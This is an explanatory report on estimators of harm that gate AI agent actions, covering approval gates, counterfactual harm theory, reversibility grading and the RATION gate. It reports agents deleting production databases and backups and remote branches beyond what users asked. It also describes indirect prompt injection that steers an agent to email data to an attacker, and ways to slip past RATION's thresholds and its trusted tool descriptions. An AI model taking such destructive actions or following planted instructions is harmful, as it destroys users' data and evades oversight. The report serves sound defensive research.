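# Learned and hand-written estimators of harm for triggering oversight of AI agents

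## How does an estimate of harm trigger oversight?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands on a computer, sending messages, making purchases or moving a robot arm. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so developers often add a gate that receives each proposed action before it takes effect and then runs it, blocks it or holds it until a person decides. The gate chooses based on an estimate of how much harm the action would do, which is supplied by a harm estimator. People can write a harm estimator by hand, as a list of conditions, or use a model that has learned from examples to recognize harmful actions.

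A gate differs from a sandbox, which is an isolated environment that restricts file and network access no matter what the agent does. Lecture slides on agent permissions from UT Austin describe the difference as two design questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask. A sandbox determines what the agent can touch. The agent can usually still do plenty of damage within those limits, and the harm estimator helps decide when it must ask.

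### Why the gate cannot ask every time

The simplest gate sends every action to a person for approval. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, came close to this by default until August 2026, when it still asked the user before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports a rate of 97% and says that developers faced dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approve carelessly, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans and only 3% of its requests for single actions, which suggests that they looked harder at the plans.

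Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, write that people cannot review every action once agents carry out long chains of them. They recommend that people make decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, with looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable. They also cite guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-defined boundaries as occasions for human approval. These recommendations are sensible as policy, but they leave open how a program should recognise a high-stakes action among several hundred ordinary ones, which is what an estimator of harm is for.

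The usual design has a name, the "approval gate", from Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. Deny rules block dangerous actions outright, allow rules pass low-risk ones, and a person gets the remainder. Too many prompts and people click "approve" by reflex; too few and irreversible damage gets through. (Where to set the threshold, and what fatigue does to reviewers, is the subject of a later section.)

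Oversight can work without involving a person every time an action is blocked. When the gate in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which can look for a safer route. The program involves the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm therefore leads to one retry, as Anthropic points out, which makes a fairly cautious estimator tolerable.

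### A folder of old backups

We use one example throughout. A developer asks a coding agent to free some disk space on a server. The agent lists the largest folders, finds 40 gigabytes of last year's database backups, and proposes the command `rm -rf /srv/backups/2025`, which permanently deletes the folder without a confirmation prompt. The gate must decide how to handle this command.

A written rule is a condition, set by people, that maps features of an action to a decision or a score. In Claude Code, a user can add the pattern `Bash(rm *)` to the list of actions that need approval, and the gate will then hold this command. It would also hold a command that deletes a folder of temporary files, because the pattern matches only the text of the command. Anthropic's documentation warns that such a pattern also fails to match the same program in another form, such as inside a `sh -c` string.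 Another rule, in one of the modes that Anthropic documents, automatically approves `rm` for paths inside the agent's working directory, so the agent could delete the backups without approval if they were stored there.

A prompted judge is a general language model that rates the action on request, often with written rules in its instructions. Given the developer's request and the command, it might return "7 out of 10: irreversible, and the request does not mention backups". Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes a similar case, in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase) and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. Anthropic explains that the judge in auto mode would block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies. The judge's instructions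 now include this principle. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a general request to clean up a repository does not authorise a force-push (a command that overwrites shared history), but a request that names the force-push does.

A trained estimator is a model fitted to labelled actions or recorded outcomes to predict harm. Suppose a team fits one to 20,000 earlier agent actions, each labelled harmful or harmless, and it returns 0.12 for the deletion, a 12% chance of harm. That number reflects how often similar commands were labelled harmful, not a hand-written condition about backups. If the 20,000 actions include hardly any deletions of backups, the estimate is not much better than a guess. This report uses "learned estimator" for both the prompted judge and the trained estimator where the distinction does not matter.

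The three outputs are a decision, a severity grade and a probability, and they are not interchangeable. For example, an event graded 7 for severity may almost never happen. A gate that combines several estimators must convert their outputs to one scale or give each estimator its own threshold.

Working gates combine fixed rules with other methods. In auto mode, fixed rules allow tools that cannot change anything and edits inside the project folder. Most other actions go to a prompted judge, which works in two stages. A fast filter first outputs a single yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and a slower stage then reasons step by step about whatever the filter flagged. Docker's *Permissions* describes a gate that applies deny patterns, then allow patterns, and handles unmatched actions according to a "safety mode" chosen for the session.

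### The harm that the action adds

The score should measure how much worse off people would be if the gate let the action run than if the agent took the default action instead, such as doing nothing or asking the user. The next section defines this formally as counterfactual harm. It is easily confused with two other things.

How alarming an action looks can differ from how much harm it does. Force-deleting a folder called "backups" looks terrible but does no harm if the company keeps an identical copy on another machine. A one-line edit that switches off the nightly backup may do far more harm, even though it looks routine.

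The other is the chance that something goes wrong whatever the agent does. Suppose the database has a 2% chance of failing beyond repair in the coming year, and that such a failure would cause a 30-hour outage whether or not the agent deletes the old backups. With the backups, staff could restore most of the records. Without the backups, staff would need another 500 hours to rebuild the records by hand. The deletion therefore adds 0.02 × 500 = 10 hours of expected work, but it does not add the outage. An estimator that had learned to predict trouble on this server would count the outage against the deletion as well, and would give a poor score even to a command that lists files. The estimate also depends on what happens by default. If the full disk will stop the database tonight, doing nothing also causes harm, and the deletion may leave everyone better off.

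The added harm can stay invisible for days, as a variation on a real incident shows. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, with one call to its cloud provider, according to the founder, Jer Crane, as reported in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The outage lasted around 30 hours, according to Kamel (2026), in *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds*, and staff rebuilt lost records from payment histories and email confirmations. The one backup the company recovered was several months old. If an agent had deleted that backup a week earlier to save space, the deletion would have had no effect until the company needed the backup. Whether an estimator counts such a loss depends on its horizon,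 which is the number of later steps or the length of time the estimate covers.

### Measuring the errors

In an example with invented numbers, an agent proposes 100 actions, 5 of which are harmful, and a trained estimator gives each action one of three scores.

| Estimated chance of harm | Actions | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 76 | 1 | 75 |

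If the gate stops every action with a score of 0.50 or more, it stops four actions. The miss rate, the share of harmful actions that the gate lets through, is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that it stops or sends for review, is 2 out of 95, or about 2%. Accuracy, the share of all actions that it handles correctly, is 95%, the same as it would be with no gate.

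With the threshold at 0.10, the gate stops 24 actions and catches four of the five harmful ones. The miss rate falls to 20%, the false-alarm rate rises to 21%, and accuracy drops to 79%. Judged by accuracy, this gate is much worse than the other, even though it catches twice as much harm. Accuracy is more misleading when harm is rarer. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a gate that never stops anything is 99.9% accurate.

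Anthropic reports miss and false-alarm rates for auto mode, which it calls false-negative and false-positive rates. The full gate let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the first group but blocked 8.5% of the second. The 17% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases; a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. If 10 in 10,000 actions were harmful, the full gate would, at these rates, stop about 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones, so only one stop in six would be justified. The fast filter alone would stop about 850 harmless actions.

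Miss rate and false-alarm rate describe the estimator at one threshold. Researchers can also measure how well it ranks actions across all thresholds, meaning whether harmful actions tend to get higher scores than harmless ones. They often report this as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an expected area of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The estimator in the table gets 0.83.

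An estimator is calibrated if its scores match how often actions are harmful. Of the actions with a score of 0.10, one in ten should be harmful, and in the table 2 of 20 are. An estimator can rank actions well without being calibrated, or the reverse. If every score in the table were divided by five, the ranking quality would stay at 0.83, but the gate with its threshold at 0.10 would stop four actions instead of 24. If all 100 actions had a score of 0.05, the estimator would be perfectly calibrated on this set but useless for choosing among them. A prompted judge's "7 out of 10" can't be treated as calibrated until somebody has checked how often actions scored 7 are harmful.

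### Judgments and consequences

Filling in the table requires knowing which five actions are harmful. In practice, we can determine this from people's judgments or from the actions' consequences, so a test of the estimator measures its agreement with one or the other.

Most tests use harm labels, which are judgments by a person, a model or a program that an action is harmful. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Where the employee refused, the action never ran, so there was no consequence to measure. There were also no consequences to measure in an experiment that Anthropic ran on its own product with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, but the dangerous command never ran. The testers stopped it in 13.6% of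 cases, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The test is fair for blatant commands, because hardly anyone would dispute the label, but people would dispute it in the case of last year's backups.

Even when the actions did run, the score may still be a judgment. Anthropic also had a model grade flagged sessions from real use on a scale from 0 to 10, which doesn't require anyone to count lost rows or hours. A 0 meant a reversible change, such as an overwritten scratch file, a 7 meant deleted rows in a production database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

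Estimates of harm are hard to test against consequences because any single outcome is only one of many that were possible. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev had the agent clean up duplicate cloud resources, and it destroyed a database with 2.5 years of records, along with the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Almost any reviewer would have graded that command near the top of the harm scale. Amazon's support staff then helped him recover the data within about a day, so a score based on the outcome would count only a day's outage. The reviewer's grade would still seem reasonable, since the same command would have lost the records permanently if the recovery had failed. A test against consequences needs enough outcomes, with and without the action, to tell bad luck from a bad decision.

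## What is counterfactual harm, and can it be observed?

To judge an action by its consequences, one has to know what would have happened without it. Under the counterfactual comparative account, a philosophical definition of harm, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it and benefits her if she would have been worse off. The outcome without the action is called counterfactual because it never takes place. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turned this account into a number that a program can calculate.

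### The definition

Let a be the action that the agent takes and ā the default action. The context x covers everything relevant that the action cannot change, such as a patient's medical history or the contents of a server beforehand. The outcome y is what followed, and the utility U(a, x, y) is a number for how well off the affected person ends up. Y(ā) is the outcome that the same person would have had under the default. The harm of an action that led to y is then

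h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default could have produced. The first factor is the probability of y′ under the default, given what actually happened. The second is the person's loss compared with y′, and the maximum sets it to zero when y′ would have left her no better off. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit, b. Before the action, the expected harm is the average of h over the action's possible outcomes.

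The probability of y′ comes from a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and unobserved noise. The noise stands for whatever differs between otherwise similar cases, such as a patient's genes. To calculate a counterfactual, one finds the noise values that fit what happened, keeps them, changes the action to the default and runs the equations again.

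In any single case, the gain over the default is the benefit minus the harm, since at least one of the two is zero. Averaging over cases gives the theorem that Richens and colleagues call the harm-benefit trade-off:

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

An agent that maximises expected utility will accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. To make the agent more careful, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility. With λ = 1, the agent accepts an extra unit of harm only if it comes with at least two extra units of benefit.

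### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

The main example is a disease from which half of all untreated patients recover. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, so 50% + 0.6 × 50% = 80% recover. Treatment 2 also has an 80% recovery rate, but it kills the remaining 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. In the causal model, the allergy is independent of whether the patient would have recovered untreated, which gives the following numbers for 100 patients.

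| The patient... | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| recovers with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| recovers only with treatment | 30 | 40 |
| recovers only without treatment | 0 | 10 |
| dies either way | 20 | 10 |

With no treatment as the default and a utility of 1 for recovery and 0 for death, the expected harm is the share of patients in the third row, which is zero for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 2. The expected benefit is 30% for treatment 1 and 40% for treatment 2. Both treatments are 30 points better than no treatment, as the theorem requires, but treatment 2 kills 10% of patients, all of whom would have lived without it.

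### What the recovery rates allow

Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial of either treatment would show only that 50% of patients recover without it and 80% recover with it, and many versions of the table fit those two rates.

Call the harmed share q. Harmed patients belong both to the 50% who recover untreated and to the 20% who die when treated, so q can be at most 20%. It can also be zero, because the 20% who die when treated may all be people who would have died anyway. Writing 1 for recovery and 0 for death, the general bounds are

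max{0, P(Y(ā) = 1) − P(Y(a) = 1)} ≤ q ≤ min{P(Y(ā) = 1), P(Y(a) = 0)}

The lower bound holds because an action that reduces the recovery rate by ten points must have harmed at least 10% of patients. Both ends of the range are possible here. If q were 20%, the rows of the table would be 30, 50, 20 and 0, and the trial results would be the same. A larger trial would not help, because it would only estimate the 50% and the 80% more precisely.

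Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound on harm in place of the harm itself when no causal model is available. This is safe because an agent that assumes the worst will not exceed the intended ratio of harm to benefit. But the upper bound is 20% for both treatments, so it gives no reason to prefer the first.

The problem is smaller for many actions that a gate checks. The gap between the two bounds is never greater than the chance of a bad outcome under the default, which is 50% in the medical example. Suppose a server keeps running in 99.9% of cases when the agent does nothing and in 98% when it runs a certain command. The command then harms between 1.9% and 2% of cases, so accurate records of outcomes are nearly enough to determine the rate of harm. The bounds are wide only when the default often ends badly too, for instance when the disk is about to fill up.

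Further knowledge can narrow the bounds. For treatment 2, an allergy test would establish that the harm is exactly 10%, because the allergic fifth of patients all die when treated, half of them would have recovered untreated, and nobody else dies. For treatment 1, knowing that the drug never kills anyone would establish that the harm is zero. Assumptions can also narrow the bounds, but to a wrong value. According to Richens and colleagues, readers of clinical trials commonly assume that a patient's outcome under treatment carries no information about the outcome without it. This gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% for both treatments, which is correct only for treatment 2.

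Whoever runs a simulation knows the noise, so they don't have to guess what would have happened under the default. They can save the state, including the random numbers, run the action, then restore the state and run the default. A coding agent working on a copy of a server comes close to this setup, and a later section describes how researchers rerun agents from saved states. The method measures harm in a single case only if everything apart from the action stays the same. If the agent's language model makes different random choices in each run, the two outcomes are separate draws, and even thousands of pairs give only the two outcome rates and the bounds on harm that follow from them.

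Predicting outcomes well does not guarantee that an agent knows how much harm it does. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied what an observer can infer about such an agent's beliefs. They assume that the agent acts as if guided by a causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of each decision in the environment where people observed the agent. They define the "counterfactual harm gap" as the harm that a decision causes, relative to a baseline decision, according to the agent's model. They conclude that the agent's behaviour narrows this quantity to a range but does not determine its exact value. Their printed bounds do not match their definition. In the treatment example they give 30% to 50%, which is the range for patients who recover either way, but the definition gives 0 to 20%. Their conclusion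 still holds with the corrected bounds, because an agent could predict every recovery rate perfectly while its model implied that treatment 1 harms a fifth of its patients.

### Three quantities that people call harm

An estimator can target the probability of a bad outcome after the action, the average difference from the default, or counterfactual harm. Any of these could be called "the harm of the action", but they can differ widely, as the two treatments show.

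| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of death after the treatment | 20% | 20% |
| Average gain in recovery over no treatment | 30 points | 30 points |
| Expected counterfactual harm | 0% | 10% |
| Counterfactual harm in the case of a patient who died | 0% | 50% |

The last row applies the formula for h to a single case. Of the 20 patients in 100 who die after treatment 2, 10 would have lived without it, so each of the 20 has a one-half probability of having been someone who would have lived. The row above gives the average over all patients, including those who recover.

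An estimator trained on records of whether something went wrong after each action learns the chance of a bad outcome. When outcomes are only good or bad, this estimate errs on the side of caution, because the harm can never exceed that chance. The average difference tends to underestimate harm, because gains in some cases offset losses in others.

The average difference can favour deleting the backup even when the expected harm is large. Suppose that, besides its 2% chance of causing 500 extra hours of work, the deletion saves the staff 12 hours of moving files to another disk. In 98% of cases the company ends up 12 hours ahead, and in 2% it ends up 488 hours behind. The expected benefit is 11.76 hours and the expected harm is 9.76 hours, so the average difference is 2 hours in favour of deleting. A gate that used the average difference would let the command run, while one that holds anything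 with more than five expected hours of harm would stop it.

### Default, horizon and whose welfare

To define any of these numbers, someone must choose what to compare the action with, how far ahead to look, and whose losses to count.

Richens and colleagues let whoever asks the question choose the default. A passer-by with no duty to treat a dying patient causes no harm by not treating them, if the default is to leave the patient untreated. A doctor who leaves the patient untreated against guidelines that prescribe a treatment causes harm, because the natural default is the prescribed treatment. Similarly, suppose a scheduled job will delete all of last year's backups at midnight. If the agent deletes them at 5 p.m., it does almost no harm compared with doing nothing, since the earlier deletion matters only if the database fails in the next seven hours. Compared with asking the user, who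 would have copied the backups to another machine first, the expected harm is about 10 hours of work. For a gate, the most useful default is whatever would happen if it held the action, including anything the agent would try next.

The horizon matters just as much. If the 2% risk of failure is spread evenly over the year, the deletion causes less than two minutes of expected extra work within the first day and 10 hours within the year. An estimator with a one-day horizon would let the deletion through. Harm can also shrink as the horizon grows, as it did when Amazon recovered Alexey Grigorev's database.

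The formula contains the utility of a single user, but most actions affect several people. Suppose the deletion saves one developer 12 hours, and a colleague who used the old backups for testing loses 5. If U is the total for the company, the company gains 7 hours and the harm is zero. If the gate calculates harm for each person and adds it up, the harm is 5 hours. An estimator that measures only the utility of the person who gave the instruction would leave out the colleague's loss.

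### The rival account

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, argue that the comparison with a default fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome anyway. In an example they take from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him had he still been alive. He would have been dead even without the heart attack, so its counterfactual harm is zero, yet it seems obvious that the heart attack harmed him.

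Their own definition has two main conditions. First, the person's utility must be below a default, such as what she was entitled to expect. Second, the action, rather than some alternative, must have caused this outcome rather than a better one. To check for causation, they change the action while holding some other facts fixed. The cannonball did not in fact kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

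In the backup example, the midnight job plays the same role as the cannonball. It ran but found nothing to delete. If we hold fixed that the job deleted nothing and remove the agent's deletion, the backups still exist. On this account, then, the agent harmed the company, provided the company was entitled to its backups.

Richens and colleagues reply by distinguishing the total harm of an action from its direct harm, which leaves out effects through certain causal paths. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have robbed him, the total harm is zero, but the direct harm, which ignores Alice's effect on Eve, is the loss of his property. They also doubt that one formula can cover every case, and give two examples with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob and thereby prevents Eve from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead to save him from being tortured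 to death by Eve. Only the theft seems to harm Bob, so the causal structure alone is not enough to determine whether an action is harmful.

Beckers and colleagues object that this lets whoever builds the model choose the paths that give the desired answer. They have a similar complaint about default actions. If the default is to prescribe the standard drug, a doctor who prescribes it does zero harm by definition, even if the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. Richens and colleagues answer that the default should then be "no treatment", which is reasonable, but they thereby concede that the definition does not determine the default. They also offer a counterexample to Beckers and colleagues' account. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed him. On Beckers and colleagues'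 account, the officer still harmed the soldier, because one may hold fixed that the other sharpshooter did not fire.

Both accounts depend on which alternatives one considers. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, which is less than the 10 seconds its driver, Bob, is allowed for taking over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the counterfactual harm is zero, and on the causal account the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob says that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an alternative, he was strictly harmed. Similarly, whether a coding agent harmed its user can depend on whether asking the user first counts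 as an alternative.

For a gate, total counterfactual harm seems the better guide, because the gate's decision affects which outcome follows. Holding the deletion saves nothing if the midnight job goes ahead anyway. The causal account is better suited to working out afterwards who was responsible. It also highlights a weakness of gates that check agents one at a time. If two agents are each about to delete the folder, and each would do so without the other, neither deletion alone changes the outcome. Two separate gates could therefore both estimate zero harm and allow the backups to be deleted.

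### Why a score based on outcomes can fail

Richens and colleagues prove that no fixed score J(a, x, y), which depends on the action, the context and the outcome, can replace counterfactuals in every environment. Such scores include ordinary rewards and models of human feedback. For example, a developer could give a death after treatment 2 a worse score than a death after treatment 1, but this works only as long as the environment stays the same. The theorem assumes that, in some context, the utilities of the default and of two other actions overlap, so that the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of the others. There is then some change in how outcomes come about after which an agent that maximises the average of J may choose needlessly harmful actions, meaning that another option has at least the same expected utility and less expected harm. Retraining the agent in the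 new environment does not help if J stays the same.

The proof relies on the fact that different tables of patients can give the same recovery rates. Two treatments can have equal recovery rates while the first harms more patients than the second in one possible world and fewer in another. Because the recovery rates are the same in both worlds, the average of J for each treatment is too. Whichever treatment J favours is therefore the more harmful one in one of the worlds.

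The theorem does not establish how often such changes occur. The harm-averse agent that Richens and colleagues recommend avoids the problem only because they assume it knows the true causal model of the new world. New harm labels from people who understand the new world would amount to a new J, which the theorem does not rule out.

Penalising uncertainty is no substitute for estimating harm, as another example shows. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. If the assistant maximises the average return minus a penalty on its variance, it never makes the clever trade, whatever the size of the penalty. It rescales or cancels the investment instead, because the penalty also covers market swings that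 the assistant did not cause. An assistant with a high enough aversion to harm makes the trade.

Richens and colleagues also apply their definition to doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They use a model fitted to randomised trials to predict how much a daily dose reduces symptoms. The default is a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 milligrams a day, but with λ = 100 the best dose falls to 17.3 milligrams. Accepting a 2% smaller average effect reduces the expected harm by 90%, and accepting a 0.2% smaller effect halves it.

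These percentages make the benefit look larger than it is. With the paper's formula and parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 milligrams is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. Cutting the harm by 90% gives up about 0.2 points of improvement to avoid less than 0.005 points of harm, which is why it takes such a large λ to change the dose. The trials measured symptoms, but the harm is calculated from a comparison between doses that assumes each patient's random variation would have been the same under both. If it would have differed, the harm would be larger.

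### What it takes to estimate a harm rate

In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) try to estimate harm from records of past decisions. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step, in proportion to the harm rate. The harm rate is the probability, for people in the same state, that the chosen action leads to a worse outcome than a reference action would.

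They first assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. This is a strong assumption, but a standard one, and it is enough to estimate the average effect of each action. It does not give the harm rate, for the same reason that the recovery rates did not. Li and colleagues therefore add a copula, a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one, and they have to choose the correlation ρ between a person's outcomes under the two actions. For the common Gaussian copula, the harm rate is

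Φ((r(a′) − r(a)) / σ), where σ² = σ(a)² + σ(a′)² − 2ρσ(a)σ(a′)

Here a′ is the reference action, r is the average outcome, σ(a) and σ(a′) are the standard deviations of the outcomes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose an action's average outcome is 1 point better than the reference action's, and the standard deviation is 2 for both. The harm rate is 36% if ρ = 0, 31% if ρ = 0.5, 13% if ρ = 0.9 and zero if ρ = 1. Li and colleagues say that the data cannot show which of these rates is correct, and recommend trying a range of values for ρ to see whether the conclusions hold.

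The researchers tested the method on simulated data, where they could calculate both outcomes, and its policy had the lowest average harm of the four they compared. They also applied the method to records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. A policy trained without the penalty had an estimated harm rate of 26.8% and an average outcome of 6.06. With the penalty, the harm rate was between 6.5% and 13.0%, depending on ρ and the size of the penalty, and the average outcome was between 4.90 and 5.70. The harm rates in the HIV test are the method's own estimates, so they cannot confirm that the method estimates harm correctly. The rate for the policy without the penalty is identical for all three values of ρ, although the formula depends on ρ. This suggests they varied ρ in training but not in the evaluation.

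The method would also miss the harm of deleting the backups. It compares the immediate outcomes of two actions at each step, and nothing goes wrong on the day of the deletion. When the database fails months later, the method compares the actions available that day, but the backups are already gone whichever one the agent takes. The lost hours lower the total reward, but the method doesn't count them as harm.

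## How do written rules estimate harm?

A written rule can stop an agent from deleting last year's backups long before a database fails and they are needed, because whoever wrote the rule decided in advance that losing backups is bad. Every such rule implies a rough forecast of harm. For example, the pattern `Bash(rm *)` holds any command that starts with `rm`. This implies that deletions do enough harm, often enough, to justify interrupting someone, regardless of what they delete.

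A rule set checks certain features of an action, such as the program, the folder or the amount of money, and gives the same score to all actions that share those features. The best score it could give is therefore their average harm. Suppose 2 of 100 `rm` commands delete something that takes 500 hours to replace, and the other 98 do no harm. The average is 10 hours, which is 490 hours too low for two of the commands and 10 hours too high for the rest. A rule that also checks the folder splits the commands into smaller groups, and its errors shrink if the folder is related to the harm. The people who wrote the rule sets described below relied on their own idea of what usually follows from an action, not on calculated averages.

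### Lists and grades

Allow and deny lists are the simplest rule sets. How a gate handles actions that match no rule also reflects an estimate of harm. The approval gate sends them to a person, which implies that an action nobody thought of is risky enough to interrupt someone, while running them implies that it is not.

Huang and Zhou suggest sorting actions into the lists by grading how reversible each one is and how much damage a mistake would do. Grades that are too coarse make the gate stop safe actions, while grades that are too fine take a lot of work to keep up to date.

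In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) graded 536 tools on a five-class scale. Agents use these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and other software.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
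| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act autonomously |

An action counts as restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Sending content to outsiders falls into class R4, since deleting a message does not make its readers forget it. Some rules check the arguments of a call, so calls to the same tool can fall into different classes. A call that matches no rule falls into R4.

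All 738 checks of these rules passed, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the rules, so the checks show only that the program follows the rules. Sufi reviewed 148 of the grades with the help of an AI system, agreeing with the original class in 75 cases and giving a higher one in 67. The original grades and the review are both judgments, and some of the differences came from assumptions about context, such as whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it.

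The researchers also tested several undo procedures. In one case, a colleague edited a different paragraph of a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the colleague's work in all four test files. Undoing a nominally reversible action can therefore cause harm.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores how reversible an agent's actions are, from 0 to 1. People first record which tool undoes which, and how completely. An action with an exact inverse scores up to 1, one that the agent can only partly make up for scores less, and an irreversible one scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks anything below 0.80. For example, if the agent could cancel a booking only for a fee that the rules weight at 0.3, the booking would score at most 0.7 and the gate would block it.

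In simulated customer service, average task reward rose with the gate in only 8 of 18 combinations of language model and domain. On retail tasks, it fell for five of six models. Kang and colleagues note that task reward does not measure prevented harm, so the results are better evidence of how much the gate reduces task performance than of how much harm it prevents.

Reversibility is a plausible proxy for harm because reversible losses are usually smaller, but it doesn't account for how likely a loss is or how much anyone would mind it. Deleting a temporary file is usually harmless even though it is irreversible, and a company that pays the wrong supplier may be short of cash for weeks even if it can recover the money.

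A severity scale directly includes judgments about which harms are worse. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) uses a scale from L0 to L6. Among its test tasks, deleting a file reaches at most L3 and sending data to an outsider reaches at most L4. The candidates for L6 are tasks in which the agent sends data out and then deletes it. Ranking a leak above a deletion is reasonable for most files, but wrong for the only copy of a company's accounts.

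### One call through RATION

Lists and grades usually apply to one action at a time. RATION, a gate from Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), also limits quantities that add up over a task.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to process a request for a quote and email an acknowledgement to a named address. The document contains an attacker's instructions to email the quote to an outside "auditor" and add the auditor to the system. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

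Before the agent starts, a language model assigns the user's request to a category of similar tasks. Each category has a list of permitted tools and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact third parties, and the number of tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes). The model then turns the request into explicit constraints. Here, emails may go only to the named address. Other requests might lead to a limit on each action, such as $200 per transfer, or on the total, such as three emails.

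From then on, ordinary code makes the decisions. When the agent proposes to email the auditor, the tool is on the list but the address breaks the constraint, so the gate blocks the call and returns a message naming the broken rule. The agent then goes on to other planted instructions that no explicit constraint covers. Suppose the threshold for calls that change data is four. The gate holds the fifth such call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and multiplies the threshold by 1.5, raising it to six. In the example, the agent then drops the planted instructions and finishes the user's task.

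A more persistent agent could run the call by proposing it again, because five is now within the limit. The gate would next hold the seventh call and then the tenth, so the agent could make 13 calls while receiving only three requests to reconsider. Du and colleagues suggest that a developer could send such calls to the user instead.

Each threshold is set at the 95th percentile of earlier attack-free runs of similar tasks, or at the highest value if there are fewer than 20 such runs. About one ordinary run in twenty will therefore exceed a given threshold, which is why the response is mild. The thresholds measure how unusual the agent's activity is, so a single disastrous transfer would stay below all three, and a long but harmless series of calendar updates could exceed them.

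Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks with simulated environments and measured how often the agent did what the attacker wanted. This rate is based on outcomes rather than judgments about proposed actions, but it does not measure how much damage resulted. With RATION, the rate fell from 38.7% to 16.5% on DTap, the hardest benchmark, and from 47–63% to at most 1.4% on the other three. Without attacks, the share of tasks that agents completed changed by between −5 and +2 percentage points.

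Most of the protection came from explicit constraints in the user's request, which alone cut the attack success rate on the AgentDyn benchmark from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of permitted tools lowered the rate to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds lowered it to 1.4%, though the thresholds also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. On DTap's telecom tasks, the thresholds prevented no further attacks.

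Two automated methods optimised attacks against RATION and succeeded in 12.0% and 15.7% of telecom cases, compared with 6.4% for the standard attacks. The optimised attacks mainly altered tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trusted. Restoring the original descriptions reduced both methods' success rates to 1.2%.

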